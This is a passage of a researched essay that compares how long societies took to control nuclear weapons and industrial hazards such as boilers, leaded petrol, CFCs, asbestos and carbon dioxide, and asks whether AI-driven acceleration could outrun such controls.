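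The second near-miss came on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow what these signals meant, but the submarine's officers seem not to have received the message. They had lost contact with Moscow, and the submarine was short of air and extremely hot. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was aboard B-59 rather than one of the mission's three other submarines, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

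Orlov's account appeared about forty years afterwards, and another submarine's captain doubted it. Arkhipov himself said the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and Savitsky could easily have thought he was under attack. The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused, has little evidence behind it. But Orlov's and Arkhipov's accounts both describe an exhausted captain who could have mistaken a signal for an attack, and who had a nuclear weapon that nobody in Moscow could stop him from firing.

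In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new warning system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov prevented a war, since Soviet commanders would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack. If so, several other checks could still have stopped a false alarm from starting a war. But the alarm came three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders were unusually nervous.

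People did learn from some of these dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and American engineers began fitting weapons with locks that open only with a code. American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the ordinary explosives in their bombs scattered plutonium. The United States then stopped routinely flying bombers armed with nuclear weapons. It could learn from these accidents because none had caused a nuclear explosion.

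The engineers had an easier task than the diplomats, because a better switch can fix the problem at Goldsboro, but no device can guarantee that a frightened officer will interpret a signal correctly. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads remain on high alert, so leaders might still have to judge a warning within minutes.

### Tests, warheads and treaties

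Nobody could repair much of the damage from a large nuclear war. In 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn tried to plan for recovery. Common Dreams quotes his view that the survivors could still lead "normal and happy lives", although he calculated that such a war might kill 160 million Americans. Governments have had more success correcting the harm from nuclear tests and reducing the number of weapons.

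In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test proved much larger than expected and dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People around the world then began to worry about fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They did not ban underground tests, because they could not agree on how to detect them. In remarks reproduced by HistoryCentral, Kennedy had told reporters the year before that seismographs could pick up an underground explosion but couldn't distinguish it from the Soviet Union's three or four hundred earthquakes a year, and that the Soviet government refused to allow inspections.

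That problem is now largely solved. *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*, published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant in September 2026, described a worldwide network of monitoring stations that can detect nuclear tests of various sizes. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has 179 ratifications, but it can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States is among those that haven't. Only North Korea has tested since 1998, most recently in 2017. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume American testing, and Russia said it would follow if he did.

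Those 44 states either have nuclear weapons or, in Kommersant's description, could make them. Nine have them, so the other 35 have either declined to make them or stopped. That number overstates restraint, because some of the 35 have little more than a research reactor.

Warhead numbers have fallen by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note that officials often credit arms control agreements for this, but that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use is rising again and is now about 9,745. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of increase.

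The treaties have weakened at the same time. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. Trump told a journalist the idea sounded good but apparently never replied to Russia before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. That day he called for a new and better treaty instead. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

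In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on the outcome of their regular review. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes the conference's president calling this "disastrous". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) traces the failure mainly to a dispute over whether to state that Iran had broken its obligations and could never have nuclear weapons. The treaty remains in force.

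On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no limits on weapons, or steps towards them, in their joint statement, but noted that Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said that morning that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that large cuts would be hard for him.

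### Two readings of the record

Optimists can say that people built controls on nuclear weapons within a generation. None existed in 1945, but by 1972 the main powers had stopped testing in the atmosphere, the superpowers had a direct line and their first agreement on limiting missiles, and most of the world had joined a treaty against the spread of the bomb. Pessimists can say that these measures left out the main danger, which is that any of nine governments can still start a nuclear war and no one can overrule them.

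The two sides are partly describing different dangers. The table shows the control lag, the time between the first good evidence of a danger and a measure that effectively limited it, for five of them. The dates are a matter of judgement.

| Danger | First good evidence | First effective limit | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from atmospheric tests | 1954 | Test ban of 1963 | 9 years |
| Crashes of bombers on airborne alert | About 1958 | End of routine flights, 1968 | 10 years |
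| Spread to more states | 1945 | Treaty of 1970 | 25 years |
| Growth of the superpowers' arsenals | 1949 | Treaties of 1987 and 1991 | About 40 years |
| War between nuclear-armed states | 1949 | No measure beyond deterrence | 77 years so far |

Control came fastest where a government could act alone or gave up little by agreeing, and slowest where one side might lose a war if the other cheated. The United States gave up little by ending the bomber flights because it also had missiles, and the countries that stopped testing in the air could still test underground.

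The main disagreement is over deterrence. Many optimists would count it as an effective limit, since fear of retaliation has probably discouraged nuclear-armed states from attacking each other. They may well be right. But deterrence depends on leaders correctly recognising whether they are under attack, and officers aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly got this wrong in 1962. Deterrence also has to keep working indefinitely, while dismantling a bomb permanently removes the risk that it will go off by mistake.

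So the record supports optimism about spread and testing much better than it supports optimism about war.

### What made the bomb easier to control

Several features of nuclear weapons helped, and other dangerous technologies have few of them.

The most important obstacle is the need for enriched uranium or plutonium, which Bostrom removed in his "easy nukes" thought experiment. Both usually come from large plants that are hard to hide for long, so inspectors can watch fairly few places. But thieves or smugglers could supply the material, as Nye warns. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea until investigators exposed his network in 2003.

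Governments also built the bomb themselves. According to Homeland Security Newswire, this made regulation easier than it is for AI, which private companies develop. That seems right for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because a government didn't have to overrule a profitable industry to keep its secrets. But state ownership also makes the owners harder to discipline, since a court can fine a company or shut it down, but no court could do that to the Soviet Union.

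Nuclear tests made advanced weapons easier to detect, because an explosion large enough to prove one shakes the ground far away. Detecting tests is less useful against simple bombs. The American designers were so sure of the uranium bomb used on Hiroshima that they never tested the design beforehand, and South Africa built its nuclear weapons without a test.

The table compares nuclear weapons with three other technologies, as a rough judgement.

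| Technology | Scarce ingredient | Who can make it | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | States | Large plants and tests |
| Engineered germs | None for many germs | Many laboratories | Very little before an outbreak |
| Software for attacking computers | None | States, companies and skilled individuals | Usually nothing before an attack |
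| The most capable AI models | Advanced chips, for training | A few companies, with others some months behind | Data centres, but not what the models can do |

Biological weapons lack almost everything that made nuclear weapons controllable, which helps to explain why the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for so long. AI is a mixed case. Few factories can make the chips, as with enriched uranium, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, whereas each new bomb needs more enriched uranium.

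The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also helped later efforts to control nuclear weapons, though nobody would want to repeat it. Everyone knew what the bomb did to a city before any country but the United States had one, so leaders didn't have to imagine the danger when they negotiated, as they do with mirror bacteria.

### Evidence that could change minds

Historians could settle part of the argument about luck by finding out how many barriers remained in each near-miss. For B-59, they would need the submarine's log, the orders about who could release the torpedo, and any report Savitsky made when he got home. For Petrov's alarm, Soviet General Staff records might show what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Pessimists should become less worried if the files show several more independent barriers in most cases. If the outcome repeatedly depended on one switch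 or one calm officer, optimists should give up the claim that the system was safe. The same question applies to India and Pakistan, which have fought since both tested nuclear weapons. Little is public about how close their leaders came to using them.

The best evidence about what limited the spread of nuclear weapons would be the private papers of governments that decided against building them. If ministers mostly wrote about inspections and the treaty, international control deserves much of the credit. It deserves less if they mostly wrote about cost or about American troops in their countries, and in the case of troops, more countries may arm themselves if the troops leave.

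The end of New START will provide a different kind of test. If Russia and the United States keep about 1,550 warheads deployed for the next decade without a treaty, the limit was probably close to what they wanted anyway. If they quickly load more warheads onto the missiles they have, the treaty was restraining them. But as Kristensen and Korda point out, the official figures came from declarations that the treaty required, so it will be harder to tell which has happened.

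## How long societies took to control industrial harms

Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own and any one of which could destroy a city, most dangerous technologies have been ordinary products that companies sold to willing customers. These products did their harm in many separate accidents, or so slowly that people disputed the cause. The control lag for such products has ranged from 13 years to about a century, and for carbon dioxide it has not ended.

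Ogburn counted his cultural lag from when a new law became necessary. Evidence of harm is easier to date, but people can still disagree about when it became good enough to act on.

### Boilers, cars and airliners

American steamboats began using high-pressure boilers in the 1810s, and in 1816 one exploded aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River and killed several people. Many more explosions followed. Some engineers blamed a mysterious gas, so in the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate by experiment. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people. Congress did not require pressure tests, limit the pressure or make engineers obtain licences until 1852. Even under these rules, the boilers of the overloaded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in 1865,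 and more than 1,100 people died.

The 1852 law also left out boilers on land. In 1854 a boiler exploded at a railway-car factory in Hartford, Connecticut, and killed 21 people. Twelve years later local businessmen founded a company that insured boilers and inspected the ones it insured, since it lost money whenever one exploded. Most states did little more until 1905, when a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote rules for building boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914, which states gradually adopted. North America had about 10,000 recorded boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910. The danger was well known, but many people doubted that government should regulate private property.

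How long it took to control deaths from cars depends on whether one counts them per mile or per year. In 1921 about 24 Americans died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate was 5.5 in 1966, when Congress first gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, and about 1.2 in 2024. It fell by a factor of about four and a half in the 45 years before the law and by about the same factor in the 58 years after it, so better roads and medical care probably deserve some of the credit that regulators receive. Yearly deaths still rose from about 13,000 to 51,000 in the first period, because driving grew about seventeenfold. In the second period driving grew only three and a half times, and yearly deaths fell to about 39,000.

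Airliners have the best record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which means the risk halved about every nine years. The United States began regulating aviation in 1926, when its airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers. The industry had asked for rules because frightened people wouldn't buy tickets. It also helps that pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and that investigators can work out what went wrong and tell the few companies that make airliners.

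### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in which some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could patent only the lead additive. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

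The first known victims of leaded petrol were the people who made it. In 1924 dozens of workers from a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions, according to Gulf Times' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas century after first*. The makers suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied drivers and garage workers for about seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked the government to fund more research. Sales resumed in 1926. The government didn't fund the research, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of it. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless unless somebody proved otherwise.

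The challenge came from an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured the age of the Earth and kept finding stray lead in his samples. In 1965 he argued that the average American's body contained about a hundred times the natural amount.

The lag therefore depends on which warning it is measured from. The Irish Times' *UN hosts online ‘celebration’ to mark end of leaded petrol* reports that evidence of catastrophic effects had emerged by the 1970s. Rob De Jong of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, called leaded petrol "a huge mistake from the start" but conceded that people may not have known it then. That is too generous to the makers, who knew in 1924 that the additive could kill. But the refinery deaths were much weaker evidence about exhaust fumes, which expose people to far smaller doses. The committee's mistake was easier to avoid, because a seven-month study can't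 rule out harm that takes years to appear.

The first large cuts to lead in American petrol were made as much to reduce smog as to prevent lead poisoning. Car makers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to clean up exhaust fumes, and lead ruins a converter. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed petrol without lead. The government also ordered reductions to protect health, and the industry sued and lost. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in the lead sold in petrol. After seeing that, regulators ordered refiners to remove about 90 per cent of the remaining lead by the start of 1986. Michael McFarland and colleagues later estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points in total, or two to three per person, because of exposure to lead, much of it from petrol.

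Elsewhere it took much longer. UNEP began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, when 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. Most were poor or middle-income, according to Chemistry World. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016, and Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. In 2010 Innospec, by then the main maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribery, which included paying Indonesian officials to delay the change to unleaded petrol.

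UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the worldwide end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves $2.45 trillion. These figures compare the present with an imagined world that still burns leaded petrol everywhere, so they don't measure how many people it killed in the past. They suggest how much harm the last delay did. Some governments went on allowing leaded petrol for 35 years after the American cuts, although everyone could see both the harm and a working substitute.

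### The ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They didn't burn and were safe to breathe, which made them a great improvement on earlier refrigerants, and companies later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light does.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this would release chlorine and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The process has two steps:

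Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to repeat the process, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Then progress stalled. Makers of CFCs argued that the theory was unproven, and growing use of CFCs in refrigeration and foam made up for the decline in spray cans.

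In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Existing theory had predicted a small, gradual loss around the world. It had not accounted for the icy clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone much faster in the Antarctic spring.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before scientists who had flown instruments through the ozone hole announced that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The treaty therefore came slightly before the proof, although Cassella (2026) writes in *NASA Confirms* that the world acted once scientists realised that people were to blame.

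The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* recalls that Mostafa Tolba, who helped to negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. Governments tightened it as substitutes improved, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. Poor countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances.

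This became much easier when the companies changed their minds. About twenty firms made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had fought regulation for years but accepted the idea of limits in 1986, and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. It had the laboratories to develop substitutes, and under a treaty no rival could undercut it with the old chemicals. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. These restrictions are like lowering the payoff from advancing alone in the two-rival example.

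Outsiders can also detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because old CFCs remain in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. According to Cassella, scientists now say the Antarctic hole could recover by the 2070s.

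The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. The hole would have been roughly 10 to 20 per cent larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still as common as in 2000. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) adds that it was shallower than other large holes.

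One important gap in the treaty is that it exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because experts expected only 0.5 per cent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that about 3.6 per cent escapes, and that this use grew by 163 per cent from 2000 to 2024 instead of declining. Together, the higher leak rate and the growth in use would make the leaks about nineteen times what the experts would have expected if use had stayed at its 2000 level. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the figures, estimates that the leaks delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

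Scientists had pushed back their estimates before. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that in 2006 they expected a standard measure of ozone-destroying chemicals to return to its earlier level in 2049, but by 2022 they expected this in 2066. Some of the change came from better models, and some from emissions nobody had anticipated.

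### Asbestos

Manufacturers began using asbestos widely in the late nineteenth century because it was cheap and didn't burn. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp dust was injuring workers. In 1930 two government investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined, and Britain soon set dust limits for some factories. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1999 Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in common use.

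These diseases usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1930 the investigators could see scarred lungs but few of the cancers that the same dust would later cause. A company could truthfully say that most of its current workers were healthy. Banning asbestos doesn't help people who have already breathed it, so thousands still die of it in Britain every year. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to exposure to asbestos at work, and several countries still mine it.

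### Why some lags were shorter

| Hazard | Wide use | First good evidence | Effective control | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1820s | 1816 | Inspection law, 1852 | 36 years |
| Factory boilers, US | 1850s | 1854 | Engineers' code, 1914 | 60 years |
| Cars, US | 1910s | About 1924, when the government called a national conference on road deaths | Federal standards, 1966 | About 42 years |
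| Airliners, US | 1930s | Early crashes | Rules from 1926, improving ever since | No single date |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1920s | 1924 | Cuts complete in 1986 | 62 years |
| Leaded petrol, worldwide | By the 1970s | 1924 | Last country stops, 2021 | 97 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1880s | 1898 | Ban, 1999 | 101 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1950s | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
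| Carbon dioxide | 1800s | 1979 | None yet | 47 years so far |

Other dates would change some of these lags a lot. The lag for leaded petrol was 21 years in the United States and 56 worldwide if counted from Patterson's 1965 article. The lag for asbestos was 69 years if counted from the 1930 investigation. The ozone lag was 22 years if only the end of CFC production in rich countries counts as effective control. With these dates, the American lag for leaded petrol is slightly shorter than the ozone lag, so the contrast between the two is strongest outside the rich countries.

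Visible victims seem to speed up control less than one might expect. Everyone could see the dead after a boiler explosion, yet the lags were still 36 and 60 years. Governments acted on ozone loss within 13 years, even though nobody could identify a particular person it had killed. However, there was a striking image of the ozone hole, and people feared skin cancer.

In both the slow cases (lead additives and asbestos) and the fast one (CFCs), manufacturers organised to argue that the evidence wasn't good enough. DuPont stopped when it had a substitute for CFCs to sell. The lead additive and asbestos companies mostly kept arguing, since other industries sold the alternatives. This may also explain why having only a few producers matters so little by itself. A small group of companies can agree to switch products, as the CFC makers did, or can pay for forty years of reassuring research.

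Cheap substitutes were therefore probably the biggest help, especially where the same companies could profit from them. But nine cases are too few to separate the causes reliably. For example, the ozone negotiators also had better science and worked when environmental laws were already familiar.

The Collingridge dilemma is that people learn of a technology's harms only when it has become hard to change. This describes asbestos well but leaded petrol poorly, because refiners could have changed course fairly cheaply in 1925, when leaded petrol was two years old and people had already died.

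Societies did eventually control most of these harms, usually after a great deal of damage. They could do so because they survived each failure and could undo some of the damage. Lead levels in blood fall once exposure stops, and ozone forms again naturally. But nobody can restore the intelligence that children lost to lead, or the lives of the roughly one and a half million Americans who died on the roads between 1924 and 1966. The table also leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed yet.

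### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers a wider set of cases. The agency asked experts on each hazard to date the early warnings and explain how people responded. The experts had to judge decisions by the standards of the time rather than with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency published a second volume with twenty more cases in 2013. The Pump Handle lists tobacco, mercury, the pesticide DDT and the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride among them.

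The two volumes show that long lags are common across very different industries. They include a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

The agency chose hazards that had mostly proved real, so its cases can't show how often early warnings are right. A government that acted on every warning would also act on mistaken ones. According to Cambridge Network, critics of precaution see it as a crude way to stop new technologies.

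For the first volume, the agency looked for false alarms, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include. For the second, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms, according to The Nature Institute, and accepted only four as genuine: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease.

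Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but it isn't the error rate of warnings in general, because somebody had already called all 88 cases false alarms. The reviewers also set aside those in which the science was still unsettled or no government had acted. The result mainly shows that critics of precaution often chose poor examples. It is also little evidence of how much harm needless caution does, which can be large even when the original fear was reasonable, as with the American ban on trials of strep A vaccines.

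### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is the hardest case in the table because fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. CFCs were useful in refrigerators, foams and sprays, but no country's whole economy depended on them.

Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and von Neumann mentioned the warming in 1955. A cautious date for good evidence is 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and nearly all accepted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Oil companies helped to delay action by paying to spread public doubt about the warming, although Exxon's own scientists had predicted it quite accurately.

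None of this has yet brought emissions down. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), citing the UN's latest assessment, reports that countries released greenhouse gases equal to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, too small a drop to show whether emissions have peaked. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Present policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If countries kept all their latest pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, warming would reach 2.6°C, or about 2.1°C if they also met their longer-term targets.

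Societies have gained some control over carbon dioxide emissions. Projected warming has fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when most projections under existing policies were well above 3°C. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity, so fossil fuels are slowly gaining the kind of substitute that helped to end the use of CFCs. But a power station or steelworks can run for forty years, and a company that owns an oilfield can't easily turn it into a solar business. The United States, the second-largest emitter, has also left the Paris Agreement.

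*Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) quotes Petteri Taalas, then head of the World Meteorological Organization, as saying that "ozone action sets a precedent for climate action". Ozone action shows that every country can accept binding limits, and that governments can start with weak limits and strengthen them. It is much weaker evidence that they will do the same when the limits affect nearly everything people make, heat or move.

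The damage will also be harder to reverse, because much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air for centuries, whereas CFCs gradually break down once people stop releasing them. The UN's most ambitious pathway has an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. It requires cutting emissions by 18 per cent from 2025 to 2030, but present pledges would cut them by 5 to 8 per cent. It also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible.

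## Whether past experience carries over to much faster change

Societies took between 13 years and about a century to control most industrial harms, and the harmful products usually changed slowly in the meantime. The steamboat boilers of 1852 worked much like those of 1816, so a law that came decades late still suited them. If technology changes much faster in future, late controls may no longer suit the technology they govern, and the historical record may be a poor guide for both optimists and pessimists.

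### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine simply because it is faster than they are. He was answering the many people who had assured him that a machine does only what its makers put into it, so they can always step in. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but they might need longer to understand it than it needed to finish its task. Their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can brake.

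An owner can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than he is. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he can't feel the position of his limbs.

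He also considered how much of the past is worth studying. Chess players learn from old games, but games from an earlier stage matter less as chess theory develops. War was a harder case, because nobody could train a machine to fight a nuclear war on the experience of real ones. Enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change before anyone had gathered the experience. He expected programmers to use war games instead, and warned that a machine trained this way might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

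Wiener's argument shows that people can lose control of a technology because it acts too fast, but not that technology as a whole will become that fast, or that people can't build safeguards that slow or stop it. Stock exchanges, for example, already have automatic trading halts.

### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case that change will become that fast. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

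One thought experiment compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into a decade to show what much faster change would be like. Astronauts walk on the Moon less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to calm his captain.

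If everything sped up equally, people would live through the same events faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that human thought, learning and negotiation would hardly speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. American regulators, for example, had to give at least 15 days' notice of a key meeting on a Covid vaccine, and held it almost a month after the trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

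The real Cuban crisis supports their view that time matters. According to Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles, followed by an invasion. They didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Kennedy kept the crisis secret for a week by pressuring newspapers, and in that time he and some of the others came to prefer a naval blockade. At ten times the speed, they would have had about 17 hours instead of a week.

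The argument that such an acceleration is likely depends on an equation from economics. If A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant, then

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4.

The exponent 0.75 is less than one because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which sustains technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort would have to rise 21.5-fold immediately, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year, or about 29-fold in a decade, to keep up with the harder problems. The total increase is about 620-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research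 effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

That margin is enormous, but it depends heavily on the equation. A footnote credits the economist Phil Trammell with a different version, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort because researchers eventually have to wait for experiments that can't run at the same time. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth to 19.6 per cent a year, compared with 15 per cent for ten times the normal rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once ideas also get harder to find, "the case no longer seems clear".

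Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in March 2025 that research spending explains only a modest part of past productivity growth. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work across the economy. The economists Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira doubt that AI will transform the discovery of ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the economists mostly modelled AI that cannot replace researchers, and that they made an error in their calculations.

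New technology also spreads slowly, so a century's worth of inventions made in a decade would take longer than that to reach daily life in full. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and do not claim that average incomes would double within the decade. They also expect mathematics and computing to speed up much more than drug development, which needs human trials. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that factories or hospitals will change ten times as fast.

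Even a threefold acceleration could be a serious problem if several dangers arrived together. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction, people using AI to seize power, highly persuasive propaganda, disputes over the rights of digital minds, and races to claim resources in space. Governments dealt with nuclear testing in the 1960s and ozone depletion in the 1980s, but they might have to deal with all the dangers on this list within a few years, and the same few ministers and diplomats would have to understand each one.

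### How lags and doubling times combine

A simple model shows how much the speed of change could matter. Suppose the power of a technology doubles every D years, and a society needs L years to build controls for any given level of power. By the time the controls are ready, the technology's power will have doubled L/D times, making it 2^(L/D) times as powerful as the controls were designed to handle.

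| Control lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Growth in power before control arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 20 years | 2.8 times |
| 30 years | 2 years | About 33,000 times |
| 3 years | 2 years | 2.8 times |

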